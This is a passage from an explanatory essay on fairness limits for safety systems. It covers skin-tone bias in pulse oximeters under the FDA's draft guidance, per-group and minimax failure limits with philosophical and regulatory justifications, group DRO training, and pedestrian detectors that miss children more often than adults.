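An oximeter could be correct on average in light skin but read 1.5 points high on average in dark skin. The draft requires the gap to be less than 1.5 points when saturation is above 85%, so this example is at the limit of what it would allow. On average, the reading would fall to 92%, England's emergency cut-off, at a true saturation of 92% in a patient with light skin but 90.5% in a patient with dark skin. At the 94% cut-off for seeking help, the patient with dark skin would have a true saturation of 92.5%.

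To see the consequences, suppose the random errors follow a normal distribution with a spread of two points in both groups. The chance that a patient's reading is above 94%, and that the patient is therefore not told to seek help, is as follows.

| True saturation | Light skin (no bias) | Dark skin (1.5 points high) |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 16% | 40% |
| 91% | 7% | 23% |
| 90% | 2% | 11% |

At a true saturation of 90%, the patient with dark skin is more than four times as likely to be missed. Arms is 2.0 in light skin and 2.5 in dark skin, so neither figure shows this difference. The calculation is simplified, but the measurements of Martin and colleagues are consistent with it. They note that a gap of 1.5 points is at the upper end of what they found in their five devices, which had very unequal failure rates, and suggest that the FDA consider stricter limits.

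Below 85%, the draft allows a gap of almost 3.5 points. For most patients this matters less, because a true saturation of 80% would appear as about 83.5%, which staff would still treat as an emergency. The gap matters more for people who live with low oxygen. Suppose a child with a heart defect normally has a saturation of about 85%, and the parents have set an alarm for 80%. If the oximeter read almost 3.5 points high, the alarm would not sound until the true saturation had fallen to about 76.5%. Thomas Wiswell, a specialist in newborn care on the FDA's panel, raised a similar concern about patients with critical heart conditions.

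Naresh Punjabi, a lung and sleep specialist on the panel, pointed out that a 3% drop in oxygen is a key criterion in diagnosing disordered breathing during sleep, so the draft could permit a gap larger than the drop doctors look for. Even the stricter limit would allow some undercounting. If a device had no gap at 95% and a gap of 1.4 points at 90%, a true fall from 95% to 90% would appear in a person with dark skin as a fall of 3.6 points, and the disturbance would not count under the 4% criterion in the November 2026 study.

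### Why limit the gap at all

The best argument for a gap limit is that doctors use the same cut-offs for everybody. If an oximeter read two points high in every patient, a hospital could correct for this by raising its cut-off from 94% to 96%. A higher cut-off cannot correct a gap between groups. With the oximeter in the table above, raising the cut-off to 95.5% would give patients with dark skin the protection that others have at 94%, but would also cause more false alarms in patients with light skin. The alternative is a separate cut-off for each skin tone, which staff would find hard to apply. Ali Azarbarzin, first author of the sleep apnoea study, rejects different diagnostic thresholds based on race and argues that the measurement itself should be reliable in all patients.

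This argument assumes that someone corrects for the bias common to all patients' readings. Hospitals and health services rarely do, because they own several oximeter models with different biases and apply one cut-off to all of them. The argument for limiting the difference between groups is therefore strongest where only one model is in use and its users know its bias.

A gap limit also detects a difference between groups that Arms does not show. The device in the earlier example reads one point low in light skin and one point high in dark skin. Its Arms is the same in both groups, but its bias differs by two points, so it would fail the gap limit at oxygen saturations above 85%.

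A pass-or-fail rule may also change what manufacturers build. Karla Ballman, a biostatistician on the panel, supported such a rule because it would encourage manufacturers to develop devices that work across the population. Under the 2013 guidance, reducing the gap between groups brought a manufacturer no regulatory benefit if the device's overall Arms was already low enough. Tamorah Lewis, a paediatrician on the panel, thought that tests that can detect differences between groups would help regain the trust of patients and doctors.

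As with System C in the invented example, a gap limit ignores the level of error. Suppose the oximeter in the table read 1.5 points lower in everybody, so that it was correct in dark skin and 1.5 points low in light skin. The gap would still be 1.5 points, so the device would do no better on the gap tests. But at a true saturation of 92%, it would miss 4% of patients with light skin and 16% of those with dark skin, instead of 16% and 40%. EquiOx found readings of this kind, low in all groups but less so in dark skin.

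A gap limit can even favour the more dangerous device. An oximeter that read 1.8 points high in everyone, again with a spread of two points, would have no gap and an Arms of 2.7, so it could pass all three tests. At a true saturation of 92%, it would miss 46% of patients in both groups. The device in the table misses fewer in each group but would fail because of its gap. Levelling down means narrowing a gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other. Replacing the device in the table with this one would do that, and would make the other group worse off too.

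The limit on Arms restricts the size of such biases, because a bias much larger than this would push the overall error above 3%. That is a good reason for the FDA to combine the two kinds of limit, but the example shows that the combination still allows a harmful result.

Several panel members saw this weakness. Ben Saville, a statistician, asked whether a difference between skin tones matters if both groups are within clinically acceptable limits. Jeffrey Feldman, an anaesthesiologist, suggested that the FDA should instead make sure that devices perform acceptably in every patient, whatever their skin tone. That would be a per-group limit, and to work for oximeters it would have to apply to missed hypoxaemia or to readings that are too high, because a group can have a good Arms even when its low oxygen often goes undetected.

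### Objections to the draft

Nobody in the dispute defends the old test of ten people, but the main complaint about the new one is that it requires too many. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders*, reports that two trade associations, AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, both call the figure of 150 participants arbitrary. The manufacturers' association says that the FDA based it on data from a borderline device, and that a forthcoming international standard recommends only 24. Both associations warn that testing laboratories lack the capacity for such large studies and that shortages could follow, particularly of sensors for newborns.

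Lipnick and colleagues don't object to stricter testing in general, but they share some of these worries. They expect that only one or two makers could run such studies soon. Dominant makers might then test new models instead of those already in use, and hospitals would have to buy expensive replacements that may not be better. If prices rose and fewer people could get an oximeter, the rule could harm the patients it is meant to protect. Lipnick and colleagues would let makers test on fewer than 150 people if the makers can justify it, since an accurate device needs a smaller test.

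The draft already permits a study whose size changes as results come in, though Lipnick and colleagues want the FDA to state a minimum. Ballman and several other panel members doubted that the alternative of 24 people would be enough. Dividing 24 people among skin-tone groups could leave as few as six in each.

Abrams answers the objection about cost with data from the San Francisco laboratory, which had tested 33 models priced from $10 to $5,999. Price was not strongly related to accuracy, and some cheap devices did as well as expensive ones. The data show that an accurate oximeter need not be expensive to make, but they do not resolve the objection about testing. A study with 150 volunteers costs the same for a $10 device as for a $5,999 one, and that cost is a far greater burden for a maker with small sales.

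AdvaMed adds that strict rules could drive makers out of the regulated market. A company that sells oximeters to the public can avoid FDA review by marketing them for fitness or general wellness, and many buyers will not notice the difference. At the 2024 meeting, however, the panel wanted medical oximeters sold without a prescription to meet standards at least as high as those for hospital devices, because people using them at home have no doctor at hand to question a reading.

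Other critics argue that the draft is too lenient. Its recruitment rules require a quarter of the volunteers to be in the darkest group by visual assessment, but only half of that group must have dark skin as measured by the instrument. A maker could therefore meet the rules with measured dark skin in only 12.5% of volunteers, or about 19 out of 150. Lipnick and colleagues think this flaw would be easy to fix by defining light, medium and dark skin with measured values.

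They also worry that laboratory testers often warm volunteers' hands, which improves blood flow and gives the oximeter a stronger signal than it would get from many patients. Some data suggest that warming can hide a difference between skin tones. The draft asks makers to report the strength of the pulse signals, but it does not ban warming. In EquiOx, Arms was 3.9% in real patients, above the limit that devices have to meet in healthy volunteers. If a device meets a gap limit only when hands are warm, the limit may not protect a patient in shock.

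Public Citizen supports most of the draft but wants it to do more about devices already in use. Of the 33 models, 13 failed even the 2013 accuracy standard and six had an Arms above 4%. Abrams wants the worst recalled and notes that the FDA had not recalled any oximeter for poor accuracy. He also asks that labels give the measured difference in performance between very light and very dark skin, instead of a general statement that the device performs comparably. The American Medical Association also asked for explicit warnings on devices known to be less accurate in some patients.

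Julian Goldman, an anaesthesiologist on the panel, questioned whether the FDA should apply a pass-or-fail rule before anyone understands what causes the gap. He preferred disclosure of a device's limitations. Medtronic, a large maker of oximeters, also asked for more research before the agency set limits. But a regulator can measure whether a device reads too high without knowing why. The uncertainty about causes is a better reason to doubt the laboratory test than to delay setting limits, because a test on healthy volunteers may leave out whatever makes the gap larger in patients.

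Some makers say they can already do much better than the draft requires. Masimo's chief science officer, Steven Barker, proposed to the panel that the FDA lower the limit on Arms from 3% to 2%, which would also put pressure on the company's less accurate competitors. In October 2025, *Masimo pulse oximetry found accurate across all skin tones* (Shryock, 2025) reported the company's announcement of a study in which its oximeters missed no hidden hypoxaemia. The study had only 50 patients, so it could easily have missed an uncommon error. *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the FDA cleared a new Philips sensor with an Arms of 1.6% across diverse skin tones. These figures suggest that a stricter overall limit is technically feasible, but an Arms of 1.6% does not measure the gap between groups.

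### Still a draft

Almost two years after publishing the proposal, the FDA has not finalised it. The agency's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* left oximeters off its list of top priorities, and NSF's *FDA's Roadmap for Guidance Documents 2026* describes the topic as "under construction". *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the agency moved the final version up to its second tier for fiscal 2027. The FDA intends to publish documents in that tier if resources permit, and it accepted comments on its priorities until 30 November.

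Until then the 2013 guidance remains in place, with no limit on the gap. The final version would not be legally binding either, since FDA guidance only makes recommendations. It could still influence the market, because makers normally need the agency's clearance, which they get by comparing a new device with an older one. The FDA has also asked makers to test previously cleared oximeters for differences between skin tones, and MedTech Dive reports that the agency plans to publish a list of the models labelled as performing equally well. Hospitals could use this list to decide what to buy, but Lipnick and colleagues advise caution, because a model that passes in the laboratory may still show a gap in patients.

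## A limit that the worst-served group must meet

Under a per-group limit, the kind of rule that Jeffrey Feldman in effect suggested for oximeters, a regulator accepts a system only if

max over g of r(g) ≤ L,

where r(g) is the failure rate in group g and L is the limit. The verdict depends only on the worst-served group. In the invented example, its failure rate is 10.5% under System A, 3% under B and 6% under C.

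Minimax is a related rule that needs no L. The regulator or developer chooses the available system whose worst-served group has the lowest failure rate, which in the example is B. The two rules can give different results. If L were 2%, no system would pass, but minimax would still select B, because it always selects a system, however bad the candidates are. If L were 11%, all three new systems would pass, and the regulator could choose A because it misses the fewest people.

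*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) applies a fixed limit of this kind to software. Its procedure accepts some of the labels a model assigns to data and keeps the error rate among them below a chosen target. When the researchers ran it separately on questions from three exam subjects, the error rate stayed below the target in each.

Minimax also has an advantage over equalising failure rates. As *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) points out, no group does worse under the best minimax model than under the best model with equal error rates. A developer could produce equal rates by taking the minimax model and adding errors in the groups that do better. But minimax can leave ties. If a fourth system missed 3% of group N, as B does, but only 1% of group M, minimax would rank it equal to B. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) breaks such ties by minimising the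 error of the worst-served group first, then that of the second worst, and so on.

### Justifying a policy to the people it serves worst

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls argued for the difference principle, which allows social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged members of society as much as possible. Applied to failure rates, the principle resembles minimax. A's low failure rate in M would not justify a rate of 10.5% in N if another system could reduce that rate to 3%.

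Rawls defended the principle by asking what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. The argument for an overall limit uses a similar thought experiment but has the opposite conclusion, because a person who might belong to either group is less likely to be missed under A. The economist John Harsanyi argued against Rawls in this way. Rawls replied that people in this position have no basis for assigning probabilities, and that they would not risk an intolerable outcome for a gain they could do without. This reply is not fully convincing for a safety system, because a regulator usually knows roughly how large N is, and the gain from choosing A is fewer deaths in M.

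Rawls also meant his principle for a society's main institutions, not for single products. His least advantaged are the people with the worst prospects in life, who may not be the people a particular device serves worst.

T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), held that people should act on principles that nobody could reasonably reject. A policy must therefore be justifiable to each person it affects. People may object only on their own behalf, so many small complaints cannot together outweigh one large one. Members of N can complain that A gives them a 10.5% chance of a miss when B would give them 3%, a difference of 7.5 points. Members of M can complain about B, but it raises their chance of a miss by only 2 points. N's complaint is stronger, which favours B.

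This conclusion depends on judging complaints by the risks people face beforehand. Judging them by outcomes favours A, which leads to fewer deaths. A death in M is as bad for the person who dies as a death in N, and Scanlon lets the numbers decide when complaints are equally serious. Philosophers who share Scanlon's approach disagree about which way to judge complaints, so his approach supports a per-group limit only on one interpretation.

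### Ceilings on individual risk

Safety regulators have long limited the risk to individuals. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), justifies such limits with an equity-based criterion, which starts from the premise that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. In practice, this usually means a maximum risk that no individual may face, whatever the benefits. A utility-based criterion instead compares the cost of a safety measure with the harm it prevents.

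Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats risks above a ceiling as unacceptable unless there are exceptional reasons to allow them. Below the ceiling, whoever creates the risk must still reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. HSE first published its figures in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992) and justified them mostly by comparison with other risks.

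| Yearly risk of death | Use | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Ceiling for workers | About the most that large groups of workers in any industry ordinarily accept |
| 1 in 10,000 | Ceiling for members of the public | A tenth of the workers' ceiling, and about the average risk of dying in traffic at the time |
| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for new nuclear power stations | Broadly achievable and measurable for a new station |
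| 1 in 1 million | Level below which HSE usually requires no further reduction | About the risk of electrocution at home |

A public inquiry suggested limiting the average risk to workers at a nuclear plant to 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE declined to make this a standard of tolerability because the average depends on which workers the operator counts. Including staff who do not work with radiation, for example, would lower the average without making anyone safer. A developer could likewise lower an overall failure rate by adding easy cases to the test.

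In the late 1990s, the yearly risk of death from using gas, averaged over everyone in Great Britain, was 1 in 1.51 million. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) usually requires no further action when a risk is that low. But some landlords skipped simple safety checks and put their tenants, often young people, at greater risk. HSE responded with firm enforcement and targeted publicity despite the low average.

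HSE still relies on this framework, but other regulators have set different ceilings or none. *Risk Acceptance Criteria and Risk Based Damage Stability* (Spouge and Skjong, 2015), which compares transport and other industries, lists a maximum yearly risk for members of the public near industrial plants of 1 in 100,000 in Flanders and 1 in a million in the Netherlands. It lists no ceiling on individual risk for aircraft design, where the main criterion is a matrix of accident likelihood and severity.

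Railway engineers sometimes use a criterion called minimum endogenous mortality (MEM). As Koopman (2018) explains in *Different Types of Risk Analysis*, it requires that a technical system add very little to the risks that people already face. The European railway standard EN 50126 put numbers on this in its 1999 version. It starts from the age group with the lowest death rate, children aged 5 to 15 in developed countries, and excludes deaths from illness and congenital conditions. This gives a yearly risk of 2 in 10,000. Since people are exposed to many technical systems, one new system may add only about a twentieth of that:

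2/10,000 × 1/20 = 1 in 100,000 per person per year.

This limit is ten times stricter than HSE's ceiling for the public. Death rates among children in rich countries have since fallen, so current figures would give an even lower limit.

These ceilings support the principle of a per-group limit more than any particular number. HSE acknowledges that its upper limits rarely decide a case, because most industries do much better. The limits are also not absolute, since fishermen and some smaller groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots, already faced risks above the ceiling for workers when HSE set it.

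### When the worst-served group is very small

The main objection to a per-group limit is that it can cause more deaths than it prevents. In the invented example, choosing B over A causes about five deaths in M for each one it prevents in N, and this ratio gets worse as N gets smaller. Suppose N had only 100 members and M had 99,900, with the same failure rates. B would prevent 7.5 misses in N but cause 1,998 more in M. If one miss in twenty is fatal, B would prevent less than half a death in N and cause about 100 more deaths in M. A per-group limit of 5% would still exclude A, and minimax would still favour B, because neither rule depends on group size.

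To justify B in the original example, a regulator would have to count a miss in N as worse than about five misses in M. If N had 100 people, a miss there would have to count as worse than 266 misses in M. Prioritarian philosophers give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, but a weight of 266 would be hard to defend.

A defender of the limit can answer that rejecting A rarely leaves B as the only option. The developer might improve A for members of N. Or, if staff can tell who belongs to N, they could use B for that group and A for everyone else, which would miss 625 people, fewer than either system would alone. Like separate cut-offs for oximeters, however, this may be hard to do in practice.

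People also have to use something while they wait for a better system. If A were the only candidate, a per-group limit of 5% would keep it off the market, and the existing system would continue to miss 3,450 people, compared with 1,000 under A. Even N would be worse off, with a failure rate of 12% instead of 10.5%. Minimax avoids this problem because it would rank A above the existing system.

A compromise is to combine an overall limit with a looser per-group limit. With an overall limit of 1.5% alone, the failure rate in N could reach 30%. Adding a per-group limit of 11% would prevent that but still allow A. Rawls considered a similar principle, under which a society maximises average welfare but guarantees everyone a minimum, and preferred his own. In laboratory experiments, the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer asked small groups to agree on how to distribute income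 before they knew their own shares. Most groups chose to maximise average income while guaranteeing a minimum, and hardly any chose Rawls's principle, which would maximise the lowest income. Those choices were about money, though, and people may think differently about a risk of death.

### Training a model for its worst-served group

Developers can apply minimax while they train a model. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answers are. The model may therefore learn a shortcut that works for most examples but fails for a small group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, instead minimised the loss of the worst group:

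min over θ of max over g of (average loss of model θ in group g),

where θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), needs a group label for every training example, although the finished model does not. Training repeats three steps:

1. Compute the average loss in each group for a batch of examples.
2. Multiply each group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1. The groups with the highest losses gain weight.
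3. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce the loss, counting each group's examples in proportion to its weight.

Suppose two groups each have a weight of 0.5, their losses are 0.2 and 1.0, and η is 0.5. The multipliers are about 1.11 and 1.65, so the new weights are 0.40 and 0.60. The second group gains weight until the model has improved enough on it. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which switched to the single worst group at each step, was unstable in some settings.

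Three datasets used to test group DRO each contain a shortcut, a feature that often but not always goes with the correct label. In Waterbirds, the model must distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, and waterbirds usually appear against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the model must recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, few of whom are blond men. In MultiNLI, it must decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and words such as "never" often accompany contradictions.

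At first the method helped little on two of the three datasets. Large neural networks can fit their training data almost perfectly, and once the loss is close to zero in every group, changing the groups' weights has little effect. On CelebA, group DRO classified every training image correctly but only 41.1% of new images in the worst group, the same as ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues solved this by preventing a perfect fit, either with a strong penalty on large parameters or by stopping training early. With the penalty, group DRO reached 86.7% accuracy in CelebA's worst group, compared with 37.8% for ordinary training.

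Small groups still had a larger gap between training and test performance. The researchers therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant, to give small groups more weight in training. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%. The results below come from a wider search for the best settings.

| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ordinary training | Average, group DRO |
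|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 88.9% | 94.9% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

A simpler method, showing the model examples from each group equally often, came close to group DRO on the two image datasets. On MultiNLI, its worst-group accuracy was only 64.8%, lower than with ordinary training.

Group DRO reduces the worst group's error but does not guarantee that this error will fall below a given limit L. The best Waterbirds model got 8.6% of its worst group wrong and would have failed a limit of 5%. A regulator also needs results on new data, because the first CelebA model looked perfect in training but was wrong about more than half of its worst group on new data.

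Researchers still compare new methods with group DRO. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) uses it as a baseline and reports a worst-group accuracy of 74.5% on CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset, compared with an average of 78.9%. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) presents a method with the same objective that also protects the privacy of the training data, which matters when group labels record sensitive information such as race.

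Many developers have no group labels, and *NeuronTune* (2025) describes improving worst-group accuracy without them as challenging. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports results for older methods on Waterbirds. Ordinary training reached 64.9% accuracy in the worst group. Concentrating on the examples with the highest losses, whatever their group, raised this to 73.1%. Giving more weight to examples that were difficult for a second model, deliberately trained to be biased, raised it to 79.1%. Newer methods may do better, but these results are all well below the 91.4% that group DRO achieved with labels. Developers who train without labels still need them in testing to calculate the failure rate for each group.

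A model's single worst group can also be a poor basis for choosing between versions of it. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) explains that adding groups can lower the measured worst-group accuracy but never raise it, and that one small, difficult group can lower it a lot. In its tests with the most groups, choosing a version by its three worst groups almost always gave fairer results than choosing by the worst group alone.

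### How to set the limit

A per-group limit also needs a value for L. One option is to compare the harm each error does with the cost of preventing it. Spouge and Skjong calculated that the shipping industry should value preventing a death at about $7 million. If one miss in twenty is fatal, preventing a miss is then worth $350,000. A regulator could set L at the point where preventing one more miss would cost more than that.

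But some costs, such as collecting training data, may be nearly as high for a small group as for a large one. Reducing the failure rate from 10.5% to 3% would be worth $131 million for 5,000 cases but only $2.6 million for 100. This method could therefore give the smallest groups the weakest protection, which defeats the purpose of a per-group limit.

A regulator could instead base L on the best rate that developers can achieve. In the invented example this is 3%, the failure rate in System B's worst-served group. Britain once set limits for some hazardous substances in a similar way. According to HSE, the maximum exposure limit was the level that employers could reasonably achieve in the type of work where exposure was hardest to control. Employers then had to reduce exposure further wherever this was reasonably practicable. Such a limit is achievable, but it may still permit a dangerous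 failure rate, and the regulator has to tighten it as technology improves.

The remaining option is to start from a tolerable yearly risk of death:

L = T ÷ (n × p₂),

where T is the tolerable yearly risk of death from the system, n is the number of times a year that a person depends on the system to detect something, and p₂ is the probability that a miss is fatal.

Suppose driverless trucks in a warehouse must detect workers on foot. HSE's ceiling of 1 in 1,000 covers all the dangers of a job, so the regulator allots a tenth of it to the trucks, which makes T 1 in 10,000. Each worker crosses a truck's path 2,000 times a year, and one miss in 1,000 is fatal because workers can usually step aside. Then

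L = 1/10,000 ÷ (2,000 × 1/1,000) = 1/20,000.

The trucks are allowed to miss a worker once in 20,000 crossings. But suppose a miss is five times as likely to kill workers who walk with a stick, because they cannot step aside as quickly. Keeping their risk of death below the same ceiling would require a limit of one miss in 100,000. Workers who cross twice as often as others would also need a stricter limit. The same L therefore does not protect every group equally. The regulator would have to set a separate L for each group or base a single L on the people for whom n × p₂ is highest.

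The result also depends heavily on T. With the MEM figure of 1 in 100,000, the general limit for the trucks would be one miss in 200,000 crossings. *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) set a target for cars of two fatal crashes per 10 billion vehicle miles, based on the safety record of commercial aviation. This is less than a fiftieth of the fatal crash rate on American roads at the time.

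Carmakers already make similar calculations under ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that can arise even when no component has broken. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developer chooses a benchmark, derives an acceptable risk from it, and converts this into a target for testing. For an automatic emergency brake, the benchmark could be how often human drivers cause rear-end collisions, and the developer can add a safety factor. The calculation uses an average over all traffic. To set a per-group limit, the developer would have to repeat it with each group's own values of n and p₂, which ordinary traffic statistics may not include.

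A ceiling on yearly deaths suits machines that create a danger, such as the trucks, better than devices that detect an illness people already have. If everyone in the invented example has one case a year and one miss in twenty is fatal, HSE's ceiling for the public gives an L of 0.2%. Systems A and B would both exceed this limit in both groups, although A would prevent about 122 deaths a year and B about 46 compared with the existing system. For such a device, a regulator has better reason to base L on the best rate developers can achieve.

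## No group worse off than before: pedestrian detection and automated vehicles

A per-group limit requires the regulator to choose a number. The baseline rule does not, because the standard is the performance of whatever the new system replaces. A regulator accepts the new system only if

r_new(g) ≤ r_old(g) for every group g,

where r_old(g) and r_new(g) are group g's failure rates under the existing and the new system. In the invented example, this rule would allow System A, which a per-group limit of 5% would block.

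For an automated vehicle, the existing system is a human driver. Nobody records how often drivers overlook pedestrians without hitting them, so a regulator has to compare injuries or deaths instead of failure rates.

### Why a fall in total deaths may not be enough

A weaker rule, known in the car industry as a positive risk balance, requires only that total harm falls. A German government commission on ethics adopted it in 2017, and German carmakers have since made it their main criterion. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), safety engineer Philip Koopman and law professor William Widen call it necessary but insufficient. They imagine a case where total deaths fall by half, but everyone harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus. They also quote a less extreme case from another researcher, in which automated vehicles kill 100 more pedestrians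 but 1,000 fewer car occupants, so total deaths fall by 900.

Koopman and Widen call this risk transfer and want developers to minimise or eliminate it, especially when it harms vulnerable people such as children, road workers or people with disabilities. In slides for a talk, Koopman (2024) adds that developers should make an extra effort to reduce the risk to such groups. A 2020 European Commission report recommends that no category of road user should face more risk than before, even if total harm falls.

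Koopman and Widen mainly argue that the public is unlikely to accept risk transfer. This is a prediction about opinion, and people may reject a policy that would save lives. A moral objection to risk transfer is that the 100 pedestrians would die so that others could travel more safely. But rejecting the vehicles would leave 1,000 occupants to die, and their families could ask why the existing distribution of deaths deserves protection. The baseline rule gives the right answer here only if exposing people to a new danger is much worse than failing to remove an old one.

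The choice is less stark if the developer can fix the problem. Koopman and Widen expect people to object to deaths that follow a pattern and that a design change could have prevented at reasonable cost. A regulator who refuses the first version may get a second one that is safer for pedestrians too. More occupants will die in the meantime, so some researchers would allow automated vehicles on the road as soon as they are 10% safer than human drivers overall.

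### Pedestrians with dark skin

Research on pedestrian detectors suggests which groups might be worse off if automated vehicles replaced human drivers. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, tested eight detectors on street images from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. They sorted pedestrians into two groups by skin tone, leaving out those who appeared too small for annotators to agree on. This left 387 people with light skin and 100 with dark skin.

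A detector draws a box around each person it finds. The researchers counted a detection as correct if its box overlapped enough with one drawn by a human. They measured overlap as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The scores below are average precision, which is 100% for a perfect detector and falls with both misses and false alarms.

| Required overlap | Light skin | Dark skin | Difference |
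|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.0% | 91.4% | 0.6 points |
| 75% | 67.1% | 55.9% | 11.2 points |

The detectors found people in both groups about equally well but drew less accurate boxes around those with dark skin. An inaccurate box could lead a car to misjudge the distance to a pedestrian, but that is less serious than failing to detect the pedestrian.

The difference in detection between people with light and dark skin remained when Wilson and colleagues excluded people who were partly hidden, and when they used only daytime images. Some of the difference came from the training images, which showed about 3.5 times as many people with light skin as with dark skin, so errors on people with dark skin had less influence on the model. When the researchers tripled the weight of those errors for one detector, its score at 75% overlap rose from 53.5% to 58.3% for dark skin and from 59.8% to 63.4%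 for light skin.

With only 100 people in the smaller group, a single detector's score for dark skin could be off by as much as 17 points. All eight detectors did worse on dark skin at 75% overlap, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers tested them on the same 100 people. They also saw the difference in the larger set of training images. They estimated that confirming a true difference of five points would require 4,000 people with dark skin and 12,000 with light skin.

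A larger and better-known study, *Unveiling the Blind Spots* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023), tested eight detectors on 8,311 images from European and American streets. The paper's first version reported that the detectors did 7.52 points worse on people with dark skin than on people with light skin. King's College London publicised this result in *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023).

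In a later version, the difference is only 0.44 percentage points and goes the other way. On average, the detectors missed 30.15% of people with light skin and 29.71% of people with dark skin. The reason for the change is unclear, but it was not a larger sample, since both versions used 3,513 skin-tone labels. One revised text still describes the detectors as significantly biased by skin tone just before giving the 0.44 figure. That description is probably left over from the first version.

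The small average gap also hides variation between detectors. RetinaNet, a general-purpose detector, missed 8.3% of people with light skin and 4.4% of those with dark skin. CSP, designed for pedestrians, missed 61.4% and 64.8%, respectively.

The revised result fits the earlier study better than the original result did. Li and colleagues used skin-tone labels that Wilson and colleagues had collected for their training images, and they counted a pedestrian as detected if the predicted and labelled boxes overlapped by more than 50%. At that threshold, Wilson and colleagues had also found almost no difference between skin-tone groups. Neither study therefore gives much reason to think that these detectors overlook people with dark skin more often than people with light skin.

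### Children and people in unusual positions

The evidence on children is much stronger. Li and colleagues labelled 19,524 adults and 591 children, and every detector missed children more often.

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 20.8 points |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 29.8 points |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 12.7 points |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 16.6 points |
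| Average of all eight | 23.8% | 43.9% | 20.1 points |

CSP has the smallest difference in the study but misses almost twice as many children as Faster R-CNN. A gap limit of 15 points would therefore exclude Faster R-CNN, even though it is safer for both children and adults.

The detectors missed children more often than adults in all four image collections, and the gap barely changed when the researchers removed up to 80% of the adults to make the group sizes less unequal. Size in the image is a likely cause, because children take up less of it and the detectors tended to miss small people. At night, the average miss rate rose from 19% to 38% for adults and from 41% to 63% for children, although the night images showed only about 70 children. The difference between men and women was small overall, but at night the detectors missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men.

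Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in European cities. The detectors also tended to do worse on people with their legs together, with straight arms, or seen from the side. Missing people seen from the side is dangerous because they are usually crossing the road. Hiding the lower body impaired detection more than hiding the head. When the left ankle was hidden, the miss rate rose by about 32 percentage points for ALFNet and about 9 for Cascade R-CNN, which had both the lowest overall miss rate and the smallest differences between groups.

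### From a still image to a moving car

None of these studies tested a car, but Jie Zhang, a researcher on the larger study, told King's College London that carmakers usually build on the same open-source systems, so their detectors probably have the same biases. Carmakers do not publish enough information for anyone to check this. But some of the detectors in that study missed more than half of the people in clear view, and a car that did so would be unfit for the road.

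A car's software also combines successive images, so a miss in one of them may only delay detection. Suppose a detector needs a person to fill a certain height in the image, and that it first detects an adult 1.70 metres tall at 60 metres. A child of 1.10 metres fills the same height at

60 × 1.10 ÷ 1.70 ≈ 39 metres.

The same delay in detection could be harmless on a city street but fatal on a faster road. If the car reacts in half a second and then slows by 8 metres per second every second, it needs about 19 metres to stop from 50 km/h and would stop in time for both the adult and the child. From 80 km/h it needs 42 metres, so it would stop in time for the adult but hit the child at about 26 km/h.

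Many automated vehicles also use lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and does not need street lighting. This should reduce errors caused by poor contrast between a person and the background. It helps less with detecting children, because a child reflects fewer pulses than an adult at the same distance. In a car with lidar, the problem with children is therefore more likely to persist than a problem with skin tone, though only tests of the complete vehicle can show whether it does.

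### What vehicle tests require

In 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued FMVSS 127, a US safety standard for automatic emergency braking. New cars and light trucks will have to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and brake for them automatically at speeds of up to 45 mph (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). NHTSA expects the whole standard, which also covers collisions with other vehicles, to save at least 360 lives a year.

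The standard's only scenario with a child has the child run out from behind parked cars in daylight, and its tests in darkness use adult dummies. A car could therefore pass without ever detecting a child at night, the condition in which Li and colleagues found the highest miss rates. The Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) corrected an error in the test with a hidden pedestrian but left the standard largely unchanged.

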